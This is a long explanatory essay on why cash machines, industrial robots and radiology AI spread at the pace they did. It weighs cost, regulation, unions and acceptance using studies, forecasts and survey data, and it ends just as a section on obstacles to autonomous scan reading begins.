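Laderman (1990), in *The Public Policy Implications of State Laws Pertaining to Automated Teller Machines*, cites an estimate from 1974 cost data that the cost per transaction kept falling as use increased, up to at least 43,600 transactions a month per machine. Machines were cheaper than tellers per transaction, but she also reports a finding by the economist Allen Berger that they cost the bank more per dollar withdrawn, because customers found them so convenient that they came more often and took out less each time.

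The Trustee Savings Banks changed their minds about cash machines at the end of 1978 without any new calculation. Two much larger rivals, Barclays and NatWest, were installing machines in large numbers, and Bátiz-Lazo and colleagues write that the savings banks' managers "panicked" and pressed for machines in every region. A bank that buys machines for this reason is protecting its deposits rather than saving wages, so a forecaster who compared only the machine's cost with a teller's would not have predicted the change.

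### Was the machine a branch?

American banks also had a legal problem. Federal law let national banks open branches only where state law allowed state banks to do so. In 1975, 14 states allowed statewide branching and 12 prohibited branching altogether, according to the Cato Institute. If a cash machine in a supermarket counted as a branch, banks in many places could not install one.

Whether a customer terminal counted as a bank branch became an urgent question in 1974, when a savings institution in Nebraska put terminals in the Hinky Dinky grocery stores. Store employees ran them, and customers could make deposits and withdrawals without going to a bank. *Early "Frictions" in the Transition towards Cashless Payments* (Bátiz-Lazo and Buckley, 2021) counts some 160 networks of this kind between 1974 and 1982. One large Philadelphia savings bank chose such terminals over cash machines because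 they needed much less capital. The federal supervisor of national banks ruled in 1974 that customer terminals were not branches, but a court overturned the ruling two years later. Shared machines got a clearer legal footing only in the mid-1980s, when the court in the Marine Midland case held that they did not breach the federal limits on branching. *Innovation, Deregulation, and the Life Cycle of a Financial Service Industry* (Hayashi, Li and Wang, 2017) discusses the case.

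The same restrictions could also speed adoption. A bank that could not open a second branch had more reason to want a machine if its state let it install one off its premises. *Behind the Diffusion Curve*, a statistical study of American banks, found adoption more likely in states that barred second branches but allowed off-premises machines.

To help small banks, 23 states had passed laws by 1983 requiring a bank to open its machines to other banks for a reasonable fee. Laderman compared all 50 states in 1987, using the number of cards and machines to measure service. She found no sign that the laws improved service for small banks' customers, and some evidence that they reduced it for everyone. Having to share a network on regulated terms gives a bank less reason to build one.

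### Tests on American banks

Several economists have used the 1970s record to test what made a bank adopt. Most of them estimated a hazard rate, the chance that a bank without a machine gets its first one in a given year. A common form is:

h(t) = exp(β₁x₁(t) + β₂x₂(t) + …)

Each x is a characteristic of the bank or its market in year t, and each β measures the effect of that characteristic. Suppose a bank has a 3% chance of adopting cash machines this year and the β for hourly wages is 0.2. A wage one dollar higher would multiply that chance by e^0.2, or about 1.22, raising it to about 3.7%.

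In *The Determinants of Technology Adoption*, Hannan and McDowell (1984) followed American banks from 1971 to 1979 and found that larger banks, and banks in markets where a few firms held most of the business, adopted cash machines sooner. Gourlay summarises the study's other results. High local wages raised the chance of adoption, as the cost argument predicts. So did restrictions on branching and a large share of deposits in accounts that allowed withdrawals at any time. Banks owned by holding companies were more likely to adopt than independent ones, while a bank's profit rate made no significant difference.

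In later work with the same data, they found that a bank was more likely to adopt if a competitor already had. This fits what happened to the British savings banks, although it might also mean that banks learned from one another. Hannan and McDowell (1990), in *The Impact of Technology Adoption on Market Structure*, then showed that banks had some reason to fear losing customers, since banks had some success using machines to attract competitors' customers.

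Saloner and Shepard (1995), in *Adoption of Technologies With Network Effects*, separated two reasons why a large bank might adopt cash machines first. One is scale, because more depositors spread the fixed cost. The other is the network effect, meaning that a card is worth more to its holder when it works in more places. Before banks shared machines, customers could use only their own bank's, and branches were the natural places to put them. Saloner and Shepard therefore used the number of branches to stand for the network effect and the value of deposits to stand for scale. Between 1972 and 1979, banks with more branches or more deposits adopted the machines sooner, and the number of branches mattered more.

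That result fits neither argument well. Even if a small bank's customers trusted the machine and its directors could buy one cheaply, few people might have wanted a card that worked in only two places. Sharing machines eventually solved this problem, and by 1988 about 90% of American machines served customers of more than one institution. But sharing can't have been necessary for mass adoption, since Britain had 8,664 machines at the end of 1985, before its first shared networks began in 1986.

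Results from British tests are similar, but with less support for wages as a factor. Gourlay and Pentecost (2000), in *The Determinants of Technology Diffusion*, followed 98 banks and building societies from 1972 to 1997. Size, growth, profitability, expected prices and learning from earlier machines all affected adoption. They also used the number of staff per branch to measure the scope for saving labour, but it is not among the main factors they report. They cite an earlier study of building societies alone in which higher labour costs led to earlier adoption.

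This whole family of studies has problems. *Behind the Diffusion Curve* found that some earlier work had used too rigid a form for the hazard rate, or ignored that the data came in yearly groups, and that such choices could reverse a conclusion. It did confirm that banks in high-wage cities adopted the machines sooner. The tests also use the date of a bank's first machine, which is weak evidence of how many it later installed or how much customers used them. None of the main results includes a measure of what customers thought of the machines. If customers were about equally wary everywhere, their wariness could have delayed every bank by five years without affecting these results.

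### Who used them

Marshall and Heslop (1988) interviewed 255 users and non-users of cash machines for *Technology Acceptance in Canadian Retail Banking*. Attitudes to the machines predicted use very well, as did education, familiarity with other new technology, a liking for convenience and how much people enjoyed the social side of shopping. But people tend to think better of a machine after using it for years, so some of the favourable attitudes may be a result of use rather than its cause.

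The British savings banks found that customers feared the machine would keep their card, and that some preferred a person. Bátiz-Lazo and colleagues report that the machines worked well once people got over this reluctance, and there is little sign that this took long where machines were plentiful.

By the late 1980s, twenty years after Uppsala, between 45% and 54% of American households had a cash machine card, according to estimates that Laderman collects. About 76% had a credit card. In a 1986 survey, 32% of families earning under $10,000 a year had a cash machine card, compared with 60% of those earning $50,000 or more. Among cardholders, though, the poorest and the richest withdrew cash from the machines most often. Some of the households without a cash machine card must have been wary, but others had no bank account or lived nowhere near a machine.

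### Dividing up the delay

No one has measured how much each cause contributed to the delay, but the British dates give a rough idea. For the first five of the fourteen years before 1981, the machines were easy to cheat and could not connect to a customer's account, which supports neither the cost argument nor the acceptance argument. From 1972 to 1978, better machines were on sale, but most banks judged them too expensive for the use they would get, which fits the cost argument. In the remaining years, rivalry between banks started a rush to install them.

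Customer reluctance doesn't by itself explain any period in the spread of cash machines, though it probably contributed to the low traffic that made them look expensive. The Swedish consortium hoped to serve 1.8 million accounts but had issued cards to fewer than 2% of them by early 1974. It had only about 30 machines in two cities, so we can't tell how many of the remaining customers distrusted the machines and how many had nowhere to use a card. Institutional barriers explain more of the slow spread in the United States, although they also led some banks to adopt the machines.

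*Competing Technologies for Payments*, a later working paper on cash machines and card terminals, supports the view that customers played the smaller part in their spread. It found that rivalry, network effects and market power explained most of the spread of both, and that demand factors did not seem significant.

### The cashless society

While banks hesitated over machines that dispensed cash, many of their advisers expected cash to disappear. *How the Future Shaped the Past* (Bátiz-Lazo, Haigh and Stearns, 2013) traces the idea of a "cashless society" through the American banking industry. In 1965 Thomas Watson Jr., the head of IBM, told bankers that electronic transactions might virtually eliminate the need for cash within their lifetimes. Two years later Dale Reistad, director of automation at the American Bankers Association, thought it "nearly inevitable" that banks would move to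 a system without cheques by 1980, with a drastic fall in cash use soon after. A book based on the British television programme *Tomorrow's World* pictured the Bank of England withdrawing notes and coins in 2008.

These forecasts were based on cost. Banks had to sort every paper cheque and carry it back to the branch that issued it, which cost about $3.5 billion in 1967, and the number of cheques was rising fast. John Diebold, the consultant who had popularised the word "automation", called the cashless society a necessity. But customers chose how to pay, and the banks bore most of the cost. Americans went on writing more cheques every year until the mid-1990s.

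Some people also resisted the systems because they worried about being treated as a number, about computer errors and about having every purchase tracked. Some Christians saw in the systems the mark of the beast from the Book of Revelation. Congress responded in 1978 with a law protecting users of electronic payments, which presumably made the systems easier to accept.

The clearest failure came mainly from the banks rather than the public. In 1975 the organisation that became Visa launched a debit card called Entrée, which shops could accept wherever they took its credit card. Although surveys had found that at least 70% of bankers saw credit cards as the first step towards a cashless society, fewer than 1% of Visa's member banks issued the new card. Large banks wanted their own networks to keep rivals out, and many bankers disliked that the card could still overdraw an account. They agreed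 that cash should go but not on what should replace it. The bankers Watson had addressed went on to install machines that made cash easier to get.

### Why tellers kept their jobs, for a while

Cash machines do the task that takes up much of a bank teller's day, but their spread did not eliminate the job. The economist James Bessen explained why in *Toil and Technology* (2015). Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers at an average urban American branch fell from 20 to 13. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%.

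Multiplying the two changes gives 0.65 × 1.43, or 0.93, which means about 7% fewer urban tellers. Without new branches, the number would have fallen 35%. David Autor, an economist at MIT, reports in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015) that the whole country had about 500,000 tellers in 1980 and about 550,000 in 2010. The tellers who remained spent less time counting notes and more time selling loans and cards.

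Bessen's account is weakest on why banks opened new branches. States were dropping their limits on branching over the same years, and from the mid-1990s federal law let banks branch across state lines. Autor credits deregulation with part of the growth. If deregulation caused all of it, the machines cut teller jobs by about a third and the change in the law hid the loss. New branches may also have been smaller than old ones, in which case the fall from 20 tellers per branch to 13 overstates the machines' effect. The machines probably cut teller jobs by between 7% and 35%, and Bessen's figures can't narrow that range.

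The phone had a different effect, because it gave people less reason to visit a branch. Customers could check a balance, move money and later deposit a cheque by photographing it. In surveys by the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the share of households with a bank account that used a phone as their main way of banking rose from fewer than one in ten in 2015 to more than four in ten in 2021. The number of bank branches peaked at just under 100,000 around 2009 and has fallen since. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 550,000 tellers in 2010 and roughly 350,000 in 2023.

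Phones may not be the only reason teller jobs declined. The 2008 financial crisis and the mergers that followed closed many branches before most customers had a banking app, and people were also paying for more of their shopping by card. Still, tellers lost far more jobs in the thirteen years after 2010 than in the three decades when cash machines were spreading.

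## Why did industrial robots spread faster in some countries than in others?

Bank customers who disliked cash machines could queue for a teller, but few car buyers know or care which parts a robot welded. Acceptance of industrial robots therefore depends on the people who work beside them, the unions, the managers who buy them and the governments that tax or subsidise them. Countries differ widely in all of these, and in wages, so researchers can compare countries to see how well cost advantage and social acceptance each predict the spread of robots.

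An industrial robot is a programmable arm that welds, paints or moves parts. The American engineer Joseph Engelberger's company, Unimation, put the first ones on the market in 1961 but made no profit until 1975, according to The New York Review of Books. By the end of 1981 American factories had only about 4,700 robots, a fifth of the world's total, according to a trade association estimate cited in *Human Resource Implications of Robotics* (Hunt and Hunt, 1983).

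Factories now have 5 million robots, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, released in September 2026 by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body. *Europe is moving ahead more slowly* (Popa, 2026) reports that 603,000 were installed in 2025, up from 254,000 in 2015. The table's 2024 density figures come from the IFR's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia and Americas*.

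| | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 166 |
| United States | 38,500 | +12% | 307 |
| Japan | 36,200 | −19% | 446 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | 1,220 |
| Germany | just under 25,000 | −8% | 449 |
| World | 603,000 | +11% | 132 |

China took 59% of the robots installed in 2025 and accounted for nearly all the growth. Factories in the rest of the world installed about 249,000, roughly the same number as the year before.

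By density, however, China ranks only 22nd, with 166 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) had ranked it third, behind South Korea and Singapore, in *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024). That ranking assumed a manufacturing workforce of about 37 million, the number in IFR's *China Overtakes Germany and Japan in Robot Density*. The federation has since switched to updated Chinese labour statistics. China has about 2 million robots, so the new density implies about 120 million workers. With 37 million workers, the density would be about 540. Many explanations of China's lead in robots predate the revision, so they try to account for a density more than three times too high.

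### American forecasts for 1990

In the early 1980s the American press announced a robot revolution. Pat Choate, who wrote a widely noticed study, warned that 10 to 15 million manufacturing workers would probably lose their jobs to robots and foreign production, many of them before 1990. Two other forecasters expected as many as 1.5 million robot technicians by 1990.

Hunt and Hunt, economists at the Upjohn Institute in Michigan, thought these numbers absurd, since even the most optimistic people in the industry expected no more than 150,000 robots. They estimated how many robots each industry would buy for each use and calculated the effect on jobs from that, rather than asking which jobs a robot could in theory do. They expected 50,000 to 100,000 robots by 1990, which would eliminate 100,000 to 200,000 jobs.

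They also collected other forecasts. One came from the Robot Institute of America, the trade association, and another from Engelberger. Laura Conigliaro and Paul Aron followed the industry for investment firms. A University of Michigan team polled experts, most of them from companies that used robots. Hunt and Hunt put the number of robots at the end of 1982 at about 7,000, so it is easy to calculate the growth that each forecast needed:

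| Forecaster | American robots in 1990 | Growth needed per year from 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt and Hunt | 50,000–100,000 | 28–39% |
| Robot Institute of America | 75,000–100,000 | 34–39% |
| Aron | 94,000–95,000 | 38% |
| Conigliaro | 122,000 | 43% |
| Michigan poll | 150,000 | 47% |
| Engelberger | 150,000 | 47% |

The government kept no official count, but the usual estimate for 1990 is around 40,000 robots, which means growth of about 24% a year. Even the most cautious forecast, Hunt and Hunt's lower figure, was too high, though only by a few percentage points a year. The most optimistic forecasters expected nearly four times as many robots as that estimate.

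Forecasters had data from only a few years of fast growth. Sales rose from about 1,450 robots in 1980 to 2,100 in 1981, then barely rose in 1982 because of the recession. Forecasters couldn't tell from figures so early in an S-curve where growth would slow. Several also sold robots or worked closely with people who did.

The forecasts also relied heavily on one industry. General Motors (GM) planned to expand from 302 robots in 1980 to 14,000 in 1990 and to install about 64% of them after 1985. Hunt and Hunt warned that the car companies' finances might not allow it. They also pointed out that GM wanted more than a third of its robots for assembly, where robots were still unproven. Assembly robots would first need better technology, a reorganised factory floor, or both. Miller, in *Robotics Manufacturing*, likewise attributes the American robotics bubble to excessive optimism about what robots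 could do and how soon factories would install them.

This list does not include opposition from workers. Hunt and Hunt expected normal staff turnover to absorb the job losses in car plants, and a new agreement between GM and the United Auto Workers (UAW) to protect existing employees. They may have underestimated the unions, but the recession, car makers' finances and technology that wasn't ready seem enough to explain the shortfall.

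### The return a robot had to earn

Japan bought far more robots than the United States in the 1980s. *International comparisons of industrial robot penetration* (1989) found that robot density was much higher in Japan than in the other big market economies, which had followed similar curves. Part of the gap came from different definitions. According to the U.S. International Trade Commission, Japan counted hand-operated manipulators and machines with a fixed sequence of movements as robots, and the United States did not.

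Edwin Mansfield, who in 1961 had modelled how machines spread between firms, surveyed companies in Japan and the United States to try to explain the difference. *The diffusion of industrial robots in Japan and the United States* (Mansfield, 1989) is the full study, and *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States* (Mansfield, 1988) gives its main results. After the first firm in an industry began using robots, it took an average of 12 years for half the major potential users to follow in the United States and 8 years in Japan. Among car makers, it took 15 years in the United States and 6 in Japan.

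Mansfield's model attributed Japan's faster adoption of robots than the United States entirely to its later start, which let Japanese firms learn from American experience. The model therefore explained the difference without assuming that Japanese managers were keener on robots. Robots also spread more slowly in the United States than numerically controlled machine tools, a forerunner of robots, which half the potential American users had adopted in about 5 years.

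In 1985 the Japanese firms in Mansfield's sample had four to eight times as many robots per 10,000 employees as the American ones, depending on the industry. Mansfield thought much of this gap was due to the hurdle rate, the minimum return a firm requires before it will invest. Japanese firms often bought robots that would return 20% a year, while American firms frequently insisted on 30% or more. He estimated that Japanese firms would have used at most half as many robots if they had applied American hurdle rates.

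Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and lasts ten years. By the capital charge formula, it has to save about $23,900 a year to earn a 20% return and about $32,300 to earn 30%. A Japanese factory would therefore have installed a robot that saved $28,000 a year, but an American factory would not have, even if wages and prices were the same in both countries.

Whether this supports the cost argument depends on why the hurdle rates differed. The National Academies report general agreement that Japanese firms could raise money more cheaply in the early 1980s, in which case American firms did face a higher cost. But Mansfield also cites Robert Kaplan, an accounting scholar, who thought that American firms exaggerated their cost of capital. If Kaplan was right, they were turning down robots that would have been profitable, and the reluctance came from their finance departments rather than the factory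 floor.

*I Haven't Worked in Industry, But I'm Right About America's Robot Problem* (2025) still attributes low American investment in robots to Wall Street's demand for high returns on assets. Its publisher, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, is a Washington think tank that favours faster automation.

### Fewer workers of the right age

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, offer a different explanation for why countries differ, although it also starts from the buyer's sum. In their model, a firm automates a task when:

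W / A > P

Here W is a production worker's wage, A is the worker's output relative to a machine's, and P is the machine's rental price. If a worker earns $30 an hour, a machine rents for $20 an hour, and both do the same amount of work, the firm automates. If the worker does twice as much as the machine, the effective wage is $15 and the worker keeps the job.

Ageing matters because workers under about 55 do most of the manual production work in factories. As they become scarcer relative to older workers, their wages rise and more tasks become worth automating. Acemoglu and Restrepo tested this by comparing each country's growth in robots per thousand workers between 1993 and 2014 with the change in its ratio of workers over 55 to those aged 21 to 55. The study covered 60 countries, according to MIT News.

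Ageing alone explained about 35% of the variation in robot adoption between countries. A rise of 10 percentage points in the ratio of older to middle-aged workers was associated with 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, compared with an average increase of 3 over the period studied. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate that if the United States had aged like Germany, the gap in robot adoption between the two countries would be half as large.

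The correlation between ageing and robot adoption across 60 countries could have many causes, but it passed some useful checks. Robots might change a country's age structure by attracting or repelling migrants, but Acemoglu and Restrepo found very similar results when they predicted ageing from past birth rates. Current and future ageing predicted robot adoption, while past ageing did not. Ageing was also associated with more use of other automated machinery, such as automatic welding machines, but not of computers or hand-operated machine tools, which don't replace production workers in the same way. Schooling and women's employment did not account for the pattern.

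But ageing may also make robots easier to accept. A robot that replaces a retired welder takes nobody's job, so the union has less reason to object. Acemoglu and Restrepo leave this out of their model and attribute the whole effect to labour costs. Either cause would produce the pattern they found, with more robots where the workforce is ageing.

### What wages predict

If cost drives the spread of robots, countries with higher wages should have more of them. ITIF's *Which Nations Really Lead in Industrial Robot Adoption?* (2018), by the think tank's president, Robert Atkinson, tests this on 27 countries. Atkinson assumed that a robot system costs $250,000 and replaces two operators on each of two shifts, then used an online calculator to work out how many months it would take to pay for itself at each country's wages. His method amounts to this:

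expected density = world density / (country's payback time / average payback time)

A manufacturing worker in South Korea cost $45,960 a year, so a robot system that replaced four workers would save about $184,000 a year and pay for itself in roughly 16 months. Atkinson's calculator gave 15 months, which was 0.41 of the average payback time. Dividing the 2017 world density of 85 robots per 10,000 workers by 0.41 gives South Korea an expected density of about 207. Its actual density was 710, about 3.4 times as high.

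Other countries had far fewer robots than their wages predicted, with shortfalls of 84% in Switzerland, 80% in Australia and 61% in France. Atkinson's percentages imply almost the same expected robot density for Germany and the United States, about 390. Germany had 322 and the United States had 200, so wages can't explain the difference between them.

The formula partly explains the poor fit. It assumes that halving the payback time doubles the number of robots, which doesn't follow from how a buyer calculates the return. On Atkinson's figures, a robot system that lasts ten years and has to earn 20% a year pays only where a worker costs more than about $15,000 a year, even before running costs. With an American hurdle rate of 30%, the threshold is about $20,000. Below the threshold, a cost forecaster should expect almost no robots, rather than a proportionally smaller number. India and Brazil,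 which Atkinson lists as laggards, may have been below it for most tasks.

Industry mix accounts for some of the rest. Car makers buy between 30% and 60% of a country's robots. If two countries both have 1,500 robots per 10,000 workers in car plants and 100 in all other factories, the one where 15% of factory workers make cars has an overall density of 310, and the one where 5% do has a density of 170. South Korea has large car and electronics industries, the two biggest buyers of robots. Atkinson replies that several countries below their expected density, including Germany and the United States, also have large car industries, and that China's was relatively small. That is a fair objection to industry mix as the whole explanation, but he didn't adjust his ranking for industry mix.

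Governments also change what a robot costs. Singapore let firms deduct the full price from taxable income in the first year, and South Korea gave a tax credit. In China, Guangdong province supposedly planned to spend about $135 billion on helping firms replace workers with machines. Atkinson doubted that number and cites a consultancy's estimate of around $6 billion in Chinese subsidies. If a government pays a fifth of a robot's price, the wage at which the robot becomes worth buying also falls by a fifth, so subsidies are part of the cost advantage. Direct pressure is harder to classify. ITIF's 2025 article describes Chinese officials giving companies "administrative guidance" to install robots, and a firm that complies may not have compared costs at all.

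It is also uncertain how far China's robot density exceeds the level its wages predict. Atkinson estimated that it was 153% above the expected level in 2017. ITIF's *Chinese Manufacturers Use 12 Times More Robots Than US Manufacturers* (2023) put it at 8 times more than expected, and ITIF (2024) at 12.5 times. Both later figures use a density that the federation has since revised. Counting a workforce more than three times larger would reduce the 12.5 to around four or five. China would still have far more robots than its wages predict, and subsidies and official pressure are plausible reasons.

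Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports the federation's view that labour shortages will keep driving Chinese demand, which fits Acemoglu and Restrepo's findings. But Chinese demand can swing sharply from year to year. Popa reports that food and drink companies installed 86% more robots in 2024 and 37% fewer in 2025, and that installations in textiles fell by 92%. Neither ageing nor workers' attitudes can have changed that much in a year, so the swings probably reflect business conditions or public money.

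### Attitudes to robots

Atkinson suggests that culture may also play a part, because people in several leading countries view robots favourably, while many in lagging ones see them as "unsafe job killers". His evidence is thin, since he mentions Japan's annual Robot Award and cites a Japanese government strategy paper, not a survey, for the claim about attitudes.

Japan's record doesn't strongly support the idea that a fondness for robots explains its lead in the 1980s, because that lead should then have lasted longer. In 2017 Japan had only 27% more robots than its wages predicted, a smaller excess than Slovenia's. Its robot density in 2024 was slightly below Germany's, and in 2025 the United States overtook it in new installations.

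General questions about technology, like those in the World Values Survey, can't settle whether social acceptance predicts robot adoption. A better test would be to ask workers and managers about factory robots before their firms bought any, then compare the answers with what the firms bought. Such research is rare. Hayton (2023), in *Organisational Adoption of Automation Technologies Literature Review*, concludes that employees' involvement and readiness significantly affect whether an organisation adopts a technology. But he also cites a 1982 review of 75 studies of innovations, 90% of which explained adoption only after it had happened. Employees who are asked after robots have worked well in their firm are likely to report that they were ready for them.

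### Unions that bargained for robots

Workers' interests are easier to identify than their attitudes. Mechanix Illustrated's *Robotics Revolution* quotes a 1979 UAW position paper in which Thomas Weekley warned that workers who blamed robots for unemployment or lost income would stop being "cooperative and receptive". Their cooperation thus depended on protecting their jobs and income, and Hunt and Hunt thought in 1983 that the union's new agreement with GM gave its members adequate job security. Hunt and Hunt also expected car companies to keep retraining their own skilled union workers to maintain the robots rather than hire many outside technicians.

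According to MacroPolo (2022), German unions accepted lower pay for average workers to keep employment high as robots spread, while the best performers continued to get training and raises. This deal reduced resistance to robots, but lower wages also make robots less profitable, which should have slowed adoption slightly. German employers must also consult works councils, which are elected by staff, about new equipment that changes how people work. Even so, Germany has the third-highest robot density in the world.

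Sweden and Denmark, where most workers belong to unions, have more robots per worker than the United States, where few do. Unions also push up wages, which makes robots pay for themselves sooner, so this doesn't prove that unions favour robots. Once Atkinson adjusted for wages, Denmark was as far below its expected density as the United States. But if unions greatly slowed the spread of factory robots, Sweden and Denmark ought to be well behind the United States. Factory unions have mostly bargained over the terms for introducing robots, while unions in some other trades have won contracts that ban a machine outright.

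Robots didn't always reduce employment. *Robots and Employment*, a study of Japanese manufacturing, found that falling robot prices increased both the number of robots and the number of jobs, because the industries that adopted robots became more productive and expanded. The study is also some of the more direct evidence that cost affects how fast robots spread, since it tracks price changes within one country, where culture and law differ much less than between Japan and the United States.

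Job guarantees protect people who already have jobs. Hunt and Hunt did not expect robots to cause many layoffs, but they feared that young people looking for their first factory job would find "more and more factory gates closed". Those people were not yet union members and had no say in the bargain.

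## Why has AI assisted radiologists rather than replaced them?

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, told a conference that "people should stop training radiologists now." Radiologists are the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that software would read scans better than people within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

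Joshua Gans, an economist who was in the audience, recalls that nobody on the stage disagreed. Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice, which depended on much more than the prediction being right. Software could overtake radiologists in five years without replacing them, if hospitals were unwilling or unable to use it without a radiologist. American radiologists train for at least five years after medical school. Someone who started that training in 2016 would have joined the profession in about 2021 and might stay until the 2050s, so the advice was a forecast of hospitals' needs over more than thirty years.

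Hinton argued from accuracy and did not mention price, but his forecast also depends on cost, since it assumes that hospitals would stop paying doctors once cheap software did the work as well. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* gives the example of CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. It is free, runs on one consumer graphics card and takes less than a second per scan. The average American radiologist earned $520,000 in 2025. If that pays for 15,000 readings a year, an invented but plausible number, each reading costs about $35. A forecaster who compared that with the near-zero cost of the software would have expected automation to replace radiologists much faster than tellers or welders.

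### More radiologists, and still too few

American hospitals have kept hiring radiologists. The American College of Radiology counted 17.3% more radiologists in 2023 than in 2014. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that the number had grown by about 10% in ten years. A Yale group found growth of 12% between 2010 and 2022, according to *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. All the counts rose, though the fastest yearly pace is about twice the slowest. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, which uses more than 250 AI models, had 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

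Hospitals also kept training radiologists. Mousa reports that American programmes offered a record 1,208 posts in 2025. The Yale group found that training posts grew by 33% while the workforce grew by 12%. Part of the gap must come from radiologists leaving, because the American College found that the share who quit each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022.

There are still too few radiologists. In a 2023 survey, 69% of them said their organisation was understaffed, according to Radiology Business' *'Understaffing is ubiquitous' in radiology, according to new ACR/RBMA workforce survey*. Outpatients' scans waited more than twice as long for a reading in 2023 as in 2014, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). Radiologists' average pay rose 48% between 2015 and 2025, though probably by a little under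 10% after inflation.

These figures show that AI did not displace radiologists on Hinton's timetable. They don't show that AI saved no work, because the shortage might have been worse without it. Hinton told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He may be right, but without a date his forecast can't be tested or help a student choose a career.

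### What the surveys count

Plenty of AI software for radiology is available to buy. By December 2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, had authorised 1,039 AI tools for radiology, nearly 80% of its list of AI devices, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026). The list is still growing, but no faster than before. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) reports 86 new AI devices of all kinds in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 91 a year earlier.

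Use is harder to measure. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate of how many American radiologists use AI at all. The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR* reports a 2025 census of every radiology department in the United Kingdom. *Current State of Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Implementation in Neuroradiology Departments* (Wintermark, Allen and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of American departments that specialise in the brain and spine.

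| What the survey counted | Share |
|---|---|
| American radiologists who use any AI, 2024 | 48% |
| British departments that use any AI, 2025 | 75% |
| British departments that use AI to point out features on scans, 2025 | 58% |
| British departments that use AI to draft reports, 2025 | 11% |
| American neuroradiology departments that use any AI, 2026 | 81% |

The 48% and the 81% don't necessarily conflict, because a department with thirty radiologists counts as a user even if only two of them ever open the software. The share of individual radiologists who use AI may have stopped rising, since *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, a 2026 AuntMinnie commentary, still puts it at roughly half. None of these surveys measures the share of scans that software reads without a radiologist, but in American radiology it must be close to zero, because nearly all the authorised tools require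 a physician to read the scan too.

The surveys also found that AI saved little labour. The British census suggests that AI is not yet reducing radiologists' workloads overall. Drafting reports was the most helpful use, but only 24% of the departments that use AI this way, or about one in forty of all British departments, said it reduced their work. The American neuroradiology departments also saw little effect on their workload. They named cost, the difficulty of integrating the software and thin evidence as the main barriers to using more AI.

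### The mammogram software that Medicare paid for

Computer-aided detection (CAD), an earlier kind of software, marked suspicious spots on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, so that the radiologist would look at them again. The FDA approved it for mammograms in 1998, but in 2001 radiologists used it on fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms, the routine ones for women without symptoms.

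Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, began to pay extra for computer-aided detection (CAD) under pressure from Congress. In 2003 it paid $85.65 for a film mammogram and another $19.13 if the radiologist used CAD (Nafziger, 2010, *CAD adoption up after Medicare coverage decision*). Joshua Fenton, who led a study of the payment, estimated that the extra fee would cover the cost of the equipment after about 5,000 mammograms and be profit from then on. That implies the equipment cost about $96,000.

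By 2003 radiologists were using CAD on about 27% of the screening mammograms that Medicare covered. *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (2010) analyses Medicare's billing records, which show 39% in 2004 and 74% in 2008. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% that passes through 5% in 2001 and 74% in 2008 has a steepness of about 0.57, so adoption goes from 10% to 90% in under eight years. Greene and colleagues' median for technologies that firms buy was 27 years.

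This comes close to a natural experiment on incentives. CAD was legal and on sale for three years before it spread, and it spread after Medicare began paying for it, while radiologists' opinion of computers presumably didn't change much between 2001 and 2003. But Medicare started paying everywhere at once, so there is no comparison group of radiologists who weren't paid for using CAD, and Fenton's study could not rule out that better evidence or greater awareness had persuaded them. Clinics were also switching from film to digital mammograms, so staff no longer had to scan each film before the software could analyze it. That switch may explain some of the later growth, but it can't explain much of the first jump, which happened while most clinics still used film.

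The software did not help. In 2015 researchers with the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a network of American mammography registries, published a comparison of 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it. Radiologists found 85.3% of the cancers with CAD and 87.3% without, a difference that could be due to chance. They detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way, and the false alarm rates were almost the same. The 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD caught significantly fewer cancers when they used it.

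Mousa describes a 2004 experiment that may explain why AI has assisted radiologists rather than replaced them. Breast specialists who read mammograms with prompts from computer-aided detection software found barely half of the cancers, while another group found 68% of them on the same films without prompts. The gap was widest for cancers the software had missed, apparently because many doctors assumed that an unmarked film showed no cancer.

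By the time of the 2015 study, CAD was costing Americans more than $400 million a year. Medicare stopped paying extra for it in 2018.

CAD is a clear counterexample to the claim that machines spread as fast as they save labour, because checking its marks added to the radiologist's work. But few cases better fit the other version of the cost argument, that machines spread as fast as they make money for the buyer. The terms of the payment also mattered. Medicare paid the $19.13 on top of the mammogram fee, so nobody could earn it without the radiologist. Radiologists showed little reluctance to adopt CAD on those terms.

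### What keeps software from reading alone

Modern AI reads scans far better than CAD did, and hospitals have a much stronger reason to use it without a radiologist, but several obstacles stand in the way.

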